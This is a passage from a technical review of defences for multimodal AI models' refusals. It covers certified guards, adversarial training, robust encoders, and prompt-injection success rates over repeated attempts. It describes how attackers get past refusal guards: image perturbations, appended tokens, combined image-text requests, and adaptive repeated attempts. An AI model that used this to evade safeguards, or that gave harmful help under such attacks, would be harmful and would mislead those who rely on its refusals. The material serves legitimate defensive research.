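
An attacker who can alter the image can usually alter the text as well. Delattre and colleagues therefore certify a guard, LLaVA-Guard, against both changes at once. LLaVA-Guard reads the text, the image and a written policy, and labels the request safe or unsafe. The attacker may change the image by a limited L2 distance and add up to *d* tokens to the end of the text.

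Certifying the image with the text fixed, and the text with the image fixed, does not certify against changes to both at once, because both changes reduce the same margin. Suppose the guard flags a request on 99% of noisy copies at σ = 0.5, and the text noise hides an added token in 61% of copies. An image change of size 1 can lower the flagged share to 63%. The added token alone can lower it to 60%, because the guard might give any answer in the 39% of copies where the token is visible. Each of these is still a majority, but if the attacker makes both changes, the guaranteed share is only 34%, which is not.

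The general reason is that the worst-case guard can combine evidence from the two inputs. Each noisy pair has a likelihood ratio, which is how much more likely the pair is to have come from the attacked request than from the original. If the noise is independent, this ratio is the text's ratio multiplied by the image's ratio. The worst-case guard labels a pair safe when the product is high. Moderate ratios for both inputs can make the product high enough, and neither separate certificate accounts for that.

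The joint certificate finds the cutoff on this product at which the worst-case guard would match the vote share observed on the original request. It then calculates how often that guard would flag the attacked request. For text alone, the ratio takes only discrete values, so there may be no cutoff that matches the vote share exactly. Adding normally distributed image noise makes the product vary continuously, so exactly one cutoff matches.

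### Pairs that are harmful only in combination

Separate certificates are even less useful when the text and the image are each harmless alone, because there is then no "unsafe" verdict on either one to certify. A caption such as "Look how many people love you" is friendly under some pictures and cruel under others. Delattre and colleagues built a test from a collection of hateful memes. They separated the captions from the pictures and kept 400 pairs that LLaVA-Guard classified as safe separately but unsafe together.

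The average certified image radius was 3.76 when the attacker could also add one token, compared with 3.99 when only the image could change. These averages cover 100 examples for which at least one method certified something, so they leave out examples where no method certified anything.

The results for certified accuracy are weaker. With noise of σ = 0.5, the guard's verdict was certified for 38% of examples against an image change of 0.5 together with three added tokens. With five or more added tokens, almost no examples were certified. On MM-SafetyBench, a broader set of 1,680 multimodal requests, just 7.5% were harmful only when the image and text were combined. For those requests, the average certified image radius was 3.37 and the average text budget was 3.62 tokens.

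The calculation for each input took about 500 seconds on an H100 processor, compared with 156 seconds for image noise alone. A faster version took 44 seconds but certified smaller changes.

### Why text needs a low threshold

The guard in these experiments flags a request if the share of "unsafe" votes exceeds 0.000046, or about one in 21,700, instead of requiring a majority. The threshold comes from *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, in which Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) certified guards for text alone.

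Text certificates need a low threshold because a token, unlike a pixel, can't be changed slightly. In the main experiments, the noise replaces each token at the end of the text with probability 0.25. If an attacker adds three tokens, the noise replaces all of them in only 1.6% of copies, and if the attacker adds five, in only 0.1%. In the worst case, the guard flags the attacked request only in those copies. If the threshold were one half, no certificate could cover even one added token, because the noise replaces that token in only a quarter of copies.

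The same calculation explains the collapse at five tokens. The guard must flag more than about 98.4% of noisy copies of the original request to certify three tokens, and more than 99.9% to certify five. Even if it flags all 10,000 copies sampled, that establishes a rate of only 99.95% at the confidence level used, which is too low to certify six.

More text noise would raise the limit. When Delattre and colleagues replaced every token at the end of the text, which amounts to ignoring whatever the attacker adds, their certificate covered eight added tokens, the most they considered, for 41% of examples. The percentages in that comparison are all multiples of one seventeenth, so the comparison may rest on as few as 17 examples. Chen and colleagues warn that very large guarantees of this kind can be misleading, because a short addition such as "Do not answer this" can make a harmful request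 harmless.

Attackers who can replace words anywhere in the text are even harder to defend against. Against them, the joint certificate covered an average of only 0.33 tokens, so most examples had no guarantee against even one replaced token. Part of this limit comes from language itself. For each of 50 harmful prompts, Chen and colleagues marked the smallest set of tokens whose removal would make the prompt harmless. By their count, an average of about 2.1 tokens could be replaced before the correct verdict might change. Their best guard under random token replacement had an average certified radius of 2.02.

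### How much of the radius comes from the threshold

For images, a low threshold makes certified radii much larger. As in ordinary smoothing, an image change of L2 size *r* can lower a vote share of *p* only to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *r*/σ), but that share now has to exceed a threshold *t* instead of one half. The certified radius is therefore

σ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − Φ⁻¹(*t*)).

With *t* = 0.5, the second term is zero. With *t* = 0.000046, Φ⁻¹(*t*) is −3.91, so at σ = 1 the radius is 3.91 larger. The table gives the radius at σ = 1 for three thresholds:

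| Noisy copies flagged as unsafe | Threshold 50% | Threshold 1% | Threshold 0.0046% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 0 | 1.58 |
| 10% | none | 1.04 | 2.63 |
| 50% | 0 | 2.33 | 3.91 |
| 90% | 1.28 | 3.61 | 5.19 |
| 99% | 2.33 | 4.65 | 6.24 |

A guard that flags half the copies, and so gives no indication of whether the request is harmful, still gets a radius of 3.91, close to the average of 3.99 reported for image changes alone. That average must come from the experiments with σ = 1, since 10,000 copies at σ = 0.5 can't certify a radius above 3.61. At σ = 1 the limit is 7.22, so the 3.91 contributed by the low threshold is more than half of every certified image radius.

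Delattre and colleagues call the threshold conservative because an attack succeeds only if it removes almost every "unsafe" vote. That is true of misses, but the formula shows that the guard doesn't have to be confident. Their own attack supports this. Using the full certified budgets for image and text, it raised the "safe" share to about 74% on average, but it needed 99.995% to beat the guard. A majority-vote guard would probably have let many of these requests through.

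The threshold also affects their comparison with an older method, which shows the guard random subsets of the words and image patches. They report that when this method kept half of each, none of 100 examples exceeded the threshold. But the average "unsafe" share was 12%, about 2,600 times the low threshold, so they must have held the older method to a stricter standard.

### What the threshold costs

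A low threshold causes more refusals of harmless requests, as any one-sided guarantee does. If the system uses 10,000 noisy copies, a single "unsafe" vote exceeds the threshold. If the guard wrongly flagged one in a thousand noisy copies of a harmless request, the system would refuse that request almost every time.

Chen and colleagues chose the threshold by making 100,000 noisy copies of each prompt in a set of ordinary text prompts. If a guard flags none of a prompt's copies, its false alarm rate on that prompt is below 0.000046 with 99% confidence. They caution that this bound is not a general false refusal rate, partly because they used the same prompts to set the threshold. The bound is even weaker evidence of the false refusal rate of LLaVA-Guard, a different guard that also reads noisy images.

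In the appendix of the joint study, the guard's accuracy was 94% at σ = 0.5 and 91% at σ = 1 when noise affected only the image and the end of the text. When noise also affected the rest of the text, accuracy fell to about 33%, because random replacements destroy the meaning of the prompt. Accuracy without noise is 100%, so these figures apparently count only pairs that the guard had already labelled unsafe. They measure how often noise makes the guard miss harm, but not how often it refuses harmless requests.

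The certificate also applies to the true share of "unsafe" votes, which a running system can only estimate. If an attacker lowers that share to the threshold, a system that checks 10,000 copies has a 63% chance of seeing no "unsafe" votes. With 100,000 copies the chance falls to 1%, but checking that many would take about 26 minutes per request at the speed reported for image noise alone.

### Certifying the encoder instead of the verdict

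Smoothing only the vision encoder is much cheaper, because the language model then runs once per request. Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, average the encoder's output over noisy copies of an image. They prove that a small image change can't turn this averaged vector, or feature, too far from the original one. Let *c* be the average cosine similarity between the features of noisy copies and the feature of the original image, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way. After an image change of L2 size *r*, the similarity is at least

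2Φ(Φ⁻¹((1 + *c*)/2) − *r*/σ) − 1.

With *c* = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, a change of size 0.5 leaves a similarity of at least 0.48.

Ordinary encoders are too unstable under noise for this to guarantee much. At σ = 0.5, CLIP's similarity stayed above 0.5 only within an average radius of 0.10. Xia, Ding and colleagues raised the radius to 0.46 by adding a small network that removes noise before the encoder and another that adjusts the features afterwards.

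A guarantee about features becomes a guarantee about labels if the system chooses the label whose vector is closest to the image's features. On 50 classes from ImageNet, this gave CLIP an average certified radius of 0.82, about the same as ordinary smoothing. Refusal has no such simple rule, because the language model combines image features with the text and writes a reply token by token. Nobody has proved how far the features can move before the model answers instead of refusing. The certified feature is also a single vector summarizing the image, whereas models such as LLaVA use a separate vector for each patch.

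The results on complete multimodal models are therefore experimental. Under one attack that changed pixel values by up to 16/255, LLaVA 1.5 classified 3.8% of images correctly without the defense and 87.2% with it. The defense used eight noisy copies and added about 0.36 seconds per image. When the limit doubled to 32/255, accuracy with the defense fell to 35.2%. For a 224 by 224 image, even the smaller limit allows an L2 change of up to 24.3, about 90 times CLIP's average certified radius at the same noise level. The attacks targeted the model's recognition of image content, and none of the tests measured refusal.

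*Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, similarly finds that certification is best suited to individual perception components and that certifying the whole process from input to reply remains difficult.

### What a deployed system could claim

With current methods, a developer could claim that its guard flags a particular request and would still flag it after any image change of L2 size up to 3.76 and the addition of one token. For a 224 by 224 image, that limit allows every value to change by the same amount, about 2.5/255. The claim would hold with 99% confidence, provided the system actually refused at the low threshold and sampled enough copies to apply that threshold.

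As with ordinary certificates, a claim about the image actually received is more useful. Suppose the text is fixed, σ = 1, and the guard would flag fewer than one in 21,700 noisy copies of the received image. By the smoothing theorem, it would flag less than 0.2% of noisy copies of any image within an L2 distance of 1, and less than 3% within a distance of 2. Any image for which it would flag at least half the noisy copies must be more than 3.91 away. The system can therefore rule out that a smaller change to the image hid a harmful request that the guard would otherwise have flagged at least half the time.

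The guard's ability to recognise harm and the accuracy of a judge that reads replies both need separate evidence. To test the judge, people could check a random sample of the replies it labels harmless. If they read 300 and found no harm, they could be 99% confident that fewer than 1.6% of the replies labelled harmless were harmful. That figure would apply only to the kind of traffic they sampled, so the sample would have to include replies to noisy and attacked images.

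## What training for robustness has achieved, and what it costs

Certificates cover changes much smaller than the 8/255 limit usually used in experiments on multimodal models. To make a model withstand changes up to that limit, developers train it on attacked inputs and then test it, which doesn't prove that it is robust. Progress with this method has nearly stopped on small images but has been faster on multimodal models, though from a very low starting point.

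### Training on the worst perturbation found

Adversarial training looks for the weights θ that solve

min over θ of E[ max over |δ| ≤ ε of *L*(*f*(*x* + δ; θ), *y*) ].

Here *f* is the model, *y* is the correct label, ε is the limit on the size of the perturbation δ, and E is the average over the training data. The loss *L* measures how wrong the model's output is. The attacker's problem is the inner maximum, and the developer's is the outer minimum. In practice, training alternates between the two, searching for a perturbation of each image that raises the loss and then adjusting the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a training step with a ten-step search takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

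The search for perturbations during training finds a bad one, but not necessarily the worst. As Brau and colleagues explain, training therefore minimizes only a lower bound on the worst-case loss and guarantees nothing about perturbations that the search missed. Tests can also miss the worst perturbations, so measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on true robust accuracy. Most researchers who work on small images now use AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, which makes their results comparable but can still miss perturbations that would fool the model.

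Training with a quick version of the search can cause catastrophic overfitting, in which a model learns to withstand that search but suddenly loses its robustness to stronger attacks. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a fast method that outperforms its rivals when it works but fails in half of its runs. With an added safeguard, it succeeded in all four runs, though this would happen by chance about one time in 16 even if the safeguard had no effect. Its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 50.45%, and the only better method in the comparison required several times as much computation.

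### A record that has stood since 2024

Researchers have tracked progress longest on CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255 per value. In 2024 Bartoldson and colleagues raised the best robust accuracy from 71.07% to 73.71%, which Brau and colleagues still called the state of the art in October 2026. Attacks therefore succeed on more than a quarter of the images, whereas the earlier example of a refusal system allowed one miss in 10,000. But by Tramèr's argument, results at 4/255 may be a fairer guide to what one-sided refusal could achieve at 8/255.

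The record model trained on 500 million samples, including 300 million different images from an image generator, and its training took more than 10²¹ operations. Bartoldson and colleagues chose its size using a scaling law, a formula that predicts the results of large training runs from smaller ones:

loss = *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β + *E*.

*N* is the number of parameters in the model and *D* is the number of training images. The researchers estimated the other values from dozens of runs. The first two terms shrink as the model and the data grow, and *E* is the loss that would remain if both were unlimited. *B* and *E* depend on how realistic the generated images are.

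Even with perfectly realistic images, the formula's predicted robust accuracy levels off near 90%. People also score about 90% on the attacked images. Training a network to match them would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of 2024. If the model and data grew from the record run at the rates the formula recommends, that training would use about six trillion parameters and 20 trillion images, all showing the same ten kinds of object.

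The plateau is less certain than the slow progress towards it, because nobody has trained a model anywhere near it. The researchers also fitted a simpler formula with no minimum loss. For one set of generated images, it predicts a loss of 0.50 at 10²⁵ operations, while the main formula implies that the loss can never fall below 0.56. Both formulas were fitted to training runs thousands of times smaller than 10²⁵ operations, so those runs can't show which is right. Both also assume the current training method, and the researchers conclude that meaningful progress will need better algorithms and network designs.

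Robust models are also less accurate on ordinary images. The record model labels 93.7% of unattacked images correctly, while the best ordinary networks get nearly all of them right. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design and still finds a substantial loss, so differences in design don't explain it. But the loss depends on the size of the attack. For CIFAR-10 with an L2 limit of 0.5, which allows a change of only 2.3/255 per value if spread evenly over an image, some robust models are about as accurate as the ordinary reference model.

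### Attacks that change the right answer

To find out whether the plateau is real, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 of 10,000 attacked test images that fooled their best network. Three members of the research team labelled these images and then the unaltered originals. Their accuracy was on average 25% lower on the attacked versions. Assuming they would have labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole set would be 90.46%.

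Some of the attacked images no longer matched their labels. The researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of four labellers (the three people and GPT-4) labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of those, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, because the attack had produced a recognisable picture of something else. Others no longer showed any clear object.

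| | All attacked images | Valid images only |
|---|---|---|
| Best network | 73.7% | 79.5% |
| People, on average | 90.5% | 96.5% |

These results weaken one argument that failure is unavoidable. The 90% ceiling may come largely from how the test is scored rather than from a limit on every classifier, because a network can be marked wrong for describing an altered picture as people would.

The gaps between photographs in a sample overstate the gaps between classes, which weakens the argument that a classifier could withstand large changes to an image. If all possible images were as far apart as the CIFAR-10 images that Yang and colleagues measured, a classifier could withstand changes of nearly 27/255. But changes of 8/255 were enough to make people see a different object.

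Invalid images account for only 28% of the network's failures. In the other 1,902 cases, at least some of the labellers could still recognise the right object, so the network has a lot of room to improve. The comparison favours people, though, because the attacks targeted the network. The researchers point out that the human figures don't show how people would do against attacks designed to fool humans.

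### Why robustness may need more data

Even when a robust classifier exists, finding it can take many more examples than finding an accurate one. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved this for a simple kind of data in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018). Their main setting has two classes. Each feature's average in one class is the negative of its average in the other, and normally distributed noise hides most of the difference.

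Suppose there are 150,528 features, each with an average of +1 or −1 and noise with a standard deviation of 12. A learner sees one labelled example and uses its values as the weights for scoring new inputs. These weights are mostly noise, but the noise largely cancels out when the learner adds up the features, so the classifier is right 99.6% of the time.

If an attacker can change every feature by 0.5, they can match each change to the sign of that feature's weight, so the noise in the weights no longer cancels. The attack shifts the score by almost five times the score's average size, and the classifier is almost always wrong. If the learner averages 40 examples instead, the weights are much less noisy, and the classifier is right about 98% of the time under the same attack. In this setting, one example can be enough for ordinary accuracy, but the number needed for robustness grows roughly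 with the square root of the number of features.

The number of extra examples that robustness requires depends on the data. Schmidt and colleagues also studied features that take only two values, where a classifier that first rounds each feature needs no extra examples. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) proved that the extra examples in Schmidt and colleagues' first setting don't need labels, which makes them much cheaper to collect. Later results on CIFAR-10 suggest that extra data needn't be new photographs. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network entirely on generated images, and it reached a robust accuracy of 71.7%, above the previous record.

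### Why robustness may need larger models

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a related limit on the size of the model. Suppose a model with *p* parameters fits *n* training examples of *d* values each so closely that it also fits some of the random noise in their labels. For inputs scaled to a length of about 1, its Lipschitz constant is then at least about

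√(*nd*/*p*).

The model therefore needs about *nd* parameters to fit the examples smoothly, though about *n* can be enough for a fit that isn't smooth.

The proof uses concentration of measure. On spread-out data, a function with a small Lipschitz constant *L* stays close to its average for nearly all inputs. The chance that any particular such function matches the noise in *n* labels is therefore tiny, about *e*^(−*nd*/*L*²). A model with *p* parameters can represent roughly *e*^*p* meaningfully different functions, so one of them is likely to match the noise only if *p* is at least about *nd*/*L*².

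For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, *nd* is about 150 million, which is within the range of model sizes in the scaling study. For 1.28 million ImageNet photographs at 224 by 224 pixels, it is about 190 billion. But real images are less spread out than the theorem assumes, so a model may need far fewer parameters. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2023) proves a version for arbitrary data that requires about *n* parameters instead of about *nd*.

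The theorem also covers only models that fit noise in their training data. In the scaling study, the networks saw nearly every image only once, so they had little opportunity to memorize noise. The study's results don't suggest that size is the main obstacle either. With the same amount of computing, a network with 79 million parameters reached 71.6% robust accuracy, compared with 70.7% for an earlier network with 267 million, because the smaller one could train on more images. With realistic generated images, Bartoldson and colleagues recommend increasing model size and the amount of data at about the same rate.

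### Multimodal models with robust encoders

Malik and colleagues compared versions of LLaVA with different vision encoders, using 500 images from each of two captioning sets and four sets of questions about images. They scored captions with CIDEr, which is higher when a caption is closer to those people wrote for the same image.

The usual way to protect LLaVA is to fine-tune CLIP on attacked images while keeping its outputs close to the original ones, so that the new encoder fits the existing language model. A method called FARE does this. Malik and colleagues instead took an encoder that other researchers had trained on attacked images from the start, using image-text pairs from the web, and then trained LLaVA to work with it. In a further version, they also used adversarial training for LLaVA itself. The table gives average results, with the strongest attack in the last column:

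| Task and encoder | No attack | 4/255 | 8/255 | 8/255, strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions: ordinary CLIP | 100.3 | 9.6 | 5.1 | 1.1 |
| Captions: FARE | 87.6 | 55.0 | 39.0 | 13.0 |
| Captions: robustly pretrained | 96.1 | 81.5 | 64.1 | 41.6 |
| Captions: same, with adversarial training of LLaVA | 92.1 | 81.2 | 65.3 | 43.5 |
| Questions: ordinary CLIP | 54.6% | 14.0% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Questions: FARE | 48.5% | 30.9% | 25.9% | 14.2% |
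| Questions: robustly pretrained | 51.9% | 43.0% | 32.5% | 25.9% |
| Questions: same, with adversarial training of LLaVA | 49.4% | 43.0% | 34.0% | 30.2% |

Under the strongest attack, the robustly pretrained encoder beat FARE by 28 CIDEr points on captions and 11.7 percentage points on questions. It also beat FARE when there was no attack. A larger version made up for the loss of clean performance on captions, scoring 100.0 without an attack, about the same as ordinary CLIP. But even this version, the best one, fell to 44.2 under the strongest attack.

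The kind of adversarial training also matters. When the larger encoder had further adversarial training on ImageNet labels, its caption score fell to 82.9 without an attack and to 32.9 under the strongest attack. A label such as "golden retriever" contains much less information about a photograph than a caption does, so training on labels may discard details that LLaVA needs.

Adversarial training made LLaVA perform worse when it started from ordinary CLIP. Without an attack, the caption score fell from 100.3 to 54.8 and question-answering accuracy from 54.5% to 36.5%. Both were zero under the strongest attack. CLIP stayed fixed during this training, so the language model had to learn from features that an attacker could change almost arbitrarily.

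When it started from the robust encoder, the same training added 1.9 CIDEr points and 4.3 percentage points under the strongest attack. It worked best with the encoder fixed; when the training also changed the encoder, the caption score under attack fell from 43.5 to 35.1.

A robust encoder doesn't protect a model that also uses a fragile one. In a separate test with changes of up to 8/255, Malik and colleagues found that the average score on three tasks was 43.5 with a robust encoder alone, 6.7 with CLIP alone and 8.0 with both. This matters because some developers combine several encoders to help a model see fine detail.

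### Costs that the averages hide

Robust encoders are worse at reading text in images. On questions about such text, LLaVA's accuracy without an attack was 42.9% with ordinary CLIP, 39.0% with the robustly pretrained encoder and 31.0% with FARE. Under the strongest attack, accuracy with the robustly pretrained encoder fell to 16.4%. This matters for refusal because people can put harmful instructions inside an image. A model that can't read the instructions can't refuse them, though it may not be able to follow them either. A model that reads only part of them could miss the words that make the request harmful.

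Low contrast is also a problem for the robustly pretrained encoder. Between the mildest and most severe reductions in contrast, LLaVA's caption score fell by 95% with this encoder but only 31% with ordinary CLIP. For fog, the losses were 61% and 14%. An encoder trained to ignore faint patterns probably also misses real objects when they are faint. However, the robust encoder did slightly better than CLIP against random noise.

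Other methods for protecting CLIP lose very different amounts of clean accuracy. Fu and Zhang compare several of them on nine sets of images, with changes of up to 1/255. These are the averages for four systems:

| System | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 59.6% | 2.4% |
| FARE | 46.6% | 17.8% |
| TeCoA | 33.9% | 21.1% |
| COLA | 62.0% | 46.2% |

TeCoA, which fine-tunes CLIP on attacked images and their class names, loses 26 points of clean accuracy and gains 19 points under attack. FARE loses 13 and gains 15. COLA adjusts the features of each incoming image to fit the descriptions of the possible classes, without any training, and appears to lose no clean accuracy. But the comparison used a ten-step attack, which is weak by current standards, so COLA's results need to be confirmed with adaptive attacks, which are designed against a particular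 defense.

The small additions that Nie and colleagues make near CLIP's input reduce clean accuracy less than FARE does and need far less data. One version was trained on about 2,000 images, compared with 1.28 million for FARE. The theorem of Schmidt and colleagues is about learning from scratch, so it doesn't rule out training on so little data when most of the network already works well and stays fixed.

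In *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to limit the damage by fine-tuning CLIP to keep an attacked image's features close to those that ordinary CLIP gives the original, and to match them to the image's full caption. When images were altered by up to 2/255, LLaVA performed better with this encoder than with FARE or TeCoA, both at captioning and at answering questions. The encoder also works with an existing LLaVA without further training. Malik and colleagues argue that this kind of compatibility limits how robust an encoder can become, so developers may have to choose between an encoder they can swap in without retraining and a more robust model that they must retrain.

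### Adding noise without a vote

Malik and colleagues also tested a defense that needs no training, adding random noise to each image before an unprotected LLaVA processes it. Unlike randomized smoothing, this method involves no vote and gives no certified radius. But it raised LLaVA's performance under attack from near zero to about the level of the robustly trained models, with little effect on its performance on unattacked images.

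The noise seems to work by disrupting the attack inside the encoder. It raised the average cosine similarity between the features of attacked images and those of the originals from 0.53 to 0.71. For the robustly trained model, the similarity was already about 0.95, so the noise had little to correct.

The value of this defense depends on how much the attacker knows. The researchers describe the main setting as black-box, but their attacker has the model's weights and gradients and lacks only knowledge of the noise. Most of the benefit remained when they tested an attacker who knew about the noise and allowed for it, but they report that it does not extend to fully adaptive white-box attackers. The noise may therefore make attacks harder in practice, but the results don't support a claim of robust refusal against someone who knows the whole system.

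Changing the prompt helped even less. Warning an unprotected model that the image might contain an adversarial perturbation improved its captions only slightly under the strongest attack.

### Harmful replies under attack

Better captions under attack don't necessarily mean better refusals. In a test closer to refusal, Malik and colleagues paired attacked images with about 1,200 text prompts designed to draw toxic replies. The attacker had full access to the model. An automatic classifier then judged the replies, and the researchers counted those it scored as toxic:

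| Encoder | 16/255 | 64/255 | 128/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 573 | 503 | 541 |
| FARE | 274 | 299 | 626 |
| Robustly pretrained | 217 | 272 | 271 |
| Same, with adversarial training of LLaVA | 196 | 252 | 261 |

When the attack could change the image by up to 16/255, the best model gave toxic replies to about 16% of the prompts, compared with 48% for the model using ordinary CLIP. The best model had not been trained against this kind of attack, so the gain apparently comes from more stable vision. FARE did nearly as well at 16/255 but worse than ordinary CLIP at 128/255, which suggests that robustness to small changes may not carry over to large ones.

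All of these counts may be too low. An attacker who can change each value by 64/255 can also use any image that a limit of 16/255 allows, so the worst possible count can't fall as the limit rises. The count for ordinary CLIP fell by 70, so the search at 64/255 missed a more damaging image. The searches against the robust models may also have missed more damaging images.

On the other hand, some of the toxic replies may have little to do with the attack, because the prompts invite them and a language model might give some of them even with an ordinary photograph. A perfectly robust encoder would stop an attacker from using the image to make the model behave worse, but it wouldn't make the model refuse a text request that it already answers. Such refusals depend on safety training, which none of these experiments combined with a robust encoder.

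## Inputs outside any fixed radius, and guarantees against limited attackers

Certificates and adversarial training are both designed for an attacker who starts with an original image and alters it only by a limited amount. Someone who wants a model's help with a crime faces no such limit, and can submit a photograph, a diagram or a downloaded picture that isn't an altered version of another image.

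Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, raised this objection to most work on defenses. They counted more than fifty papers in which the attacker gets a randomly chosen input and may change it only slightly. They then looked for a real product where an attacker would need to make a change nobody could see, and couldn't find a convincing example.

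### What real attackers may submit

Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by how much freedom they have:

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input, with changes nobody can detect | None that they found convincing |
| A given input, with any changes that keep its content | Streaming a boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Anything that looks genuine to a person | Passing guards and a face-recognition camera in disguise |
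| Anything that carries a required content | Spam and malware |
| Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises faces |

A person who wants weapon instructions from a multimodal model belongs in the fourth row. They can choose both the picture and the wording, as long as the request draws out the information they want.

Pixel distance is a poor measure even for the second row. People watching a pirated match will put up with obvious changes to the picture. Shifting an image sideways by one pixel is hard to notice but counts as a large change under the usual measures.

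In the simplest attack, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits ordinary, unaltered inputs and waits for an error. When the target is a model's refusals, this means simply asking for something harmful. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a model released in September 2026, reports how the model responded to plainly harmful requests in seven languages. Without standing instructions from a developer or the filters used in products, the model gave some help with 5.3% of the requests, by a deliberately strict standard. With the instructions from Anthropic's own app, it did so for 0.5%. A guarantee about small changes to an image would not have prevented any of these failures.

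Many defenses also increase errors on unaltered inputs, which makes the test set attack easier. Ian Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors on the paper about how much this matters. He thought security depends on whether attackers can easily find and repeat an error, and that developers should weigh errors on unaltered inputs against errors on attackers' inputs by how often they expect attackers.

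If a defense adds *c* points of error on ordinary inputs and removes *g* points under attack, it reduces total error only when attacks make up more than *c*/(*c* + *g*) of inputs. In the question-answering tests by Malik and colleagues, the robustly pretrained encoder added 2.7 points of error on ordinary inputs and removed 25.9 under the strongest attack, so it reduces total error when more than about 9% of inputs are attacks. For FARE the threshold is 30%. If an error under attack does a hundred times as much damage as an ordinary one, the robustly pretrained encoder's threshold falls to 0.1%. These calculations cover only attackers who use small perturbations and leave out those who send a different picture.

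### When a radius still matters

Models increasingly read web pages, emails and screenshots on someone's behalf, and an attacker may be limited to altering a picture that belongs to another person. If the owner would notice a large change, a guarantee against small changes protects against the attacks least likely to be noticed. It doesn't stop an attacker who can add a new picture to the page, or who doesn't mind the owner noticing later.

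A radius can also be used to test whether a model's decisions are stable at all. An attacker who can submit any image can submit a slightly altered one, so a model that fails within a small radius also fails against less restricted attackers. CLIP, which collapses under changes of 1/255, is therefore vulnerable under any threat model that allows such changes.

Passing the test proves much less. Researchers originally chose small perturbations as a toy problem, hoping that the solutions would also work against other attacks. Gilmer and colleagues tested whether this held for the best defense of the time for handwritten digits, which resisted L-infinity changes of up to 0.3. When they made larger changes that left the digits easy to read, the classifier failed every time. Cruder changes, which required no knowledge of the model, typically fooled it within six tries.

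### Harm that neither part contains

Some requests are harmful only because of how the image and text combine. A photograph of a house with a week of newspapers on the doorstep is harmless on its own, and so is the question "Does anyone seem to be home?", but a burglar could use the answer when the two are put together.

Recent test sets, including those in *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) and *Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (2026), treat such pairs as a separate category. *Scenes as an Attack Surface* (2026) introduces a set of 400 questions in eight categories of harm, each paired with a picture from the web that supplies part of the request's meaning. An attacker does not need to perturb these pictures, so even an encoder perfectly robust to perturbations would not help.

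Separate checks on the image and the text would miss this harm. The joint certificates of Delattre and colleagues cover such pairs, but only those their guard already flags.

Refusing more often is a poor substitute for understanding the pair. *SafeRI* (2026) includes a test of 1,960 pairs, half with a safe visual context and half with an unsafe one. Models should help only in the safe half, so a model that always refuses gets half the pairs right, as does a model that always helps.

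### A limit on each attempt

A guarantee can do without a radius by limiting the chance that any one attempt succeeds. If attempts succeed independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* = 0.001, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is 63%. Keeping that chance below 1% would require a *p* of about one in 100,000. To show with 95% confidence that *p* is that low, testers would need about 300,000 attempts without a success, and the result would apply only to attempts like theirs.

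The formula still gives an upper limit when attempts are not independent, provided that no attempt succeeds with probability above *p*, whatever the attacker has learned from earlier ones. Each attempt then fails with probability at least 1 − *p*, so all *n* fail with probability at least (1 − *p*)ⁿ. However, a test measures the average success rate of the attempts it included. An adaptive attacker uses each failure to choose a better next attempt, so later attempts may succeed more often than that average.

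Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on repeated attempts. They concern prompt injection, in which an attacker plants an instruction in material that a model reads while working for someone else. This is a different failure from answering a user's own harmful request, but the same arithmetic applies. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, ran an automated attacker 200 times on each scenario. The table compares the number of scenarios in which it succeeded at least once with the number expected if attempts were independent and all scenarios equally hard:

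| Model and task | Successful attempts | Scenarios expected | Scenarios observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, using a computer | 2.50% | 14 of 14 | 6 of 14 |
| Opus 5, using a computer | 0.18% | 4 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Fable 5.1, using a computer | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
| Fable 5.1, coding | 9.26% | 40 of 40 | 31 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5, coding | 0.3% | 18 of 40 | 7 of 40 |

All five successful attacks against Opus 5 came in a single scenario, which would happen by chance about once in 38,000 times. VentureBeat reported a similar pattern from an Anthropic system card of February 2026, in which a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. If the attempts had been independent, eight would have been enough to reach 78.6%.

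Clustering makes a randomly chosen scenario less likely to be vulnerable, but an attacker may be able to choose the scenario. In the six scenarios where Fable 5 failed, attempts succeeded 5.8% of the time on average. If the six were equally weak, an attacker who picked one of them would have a 50% chance of succeeding within about 12 attempts.

The formula is more accurate for attacks that don't adapt. Gray Swan also worked with model developers and two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to build a benchmark of 1,804 saved attacks. Against Fable 5.1, five of 7,124 runs succeeded, or 0.07%. From that rate, the formula predicts a success rate of 1.05% after 15 attempts, and the measured rate was 1.0%.

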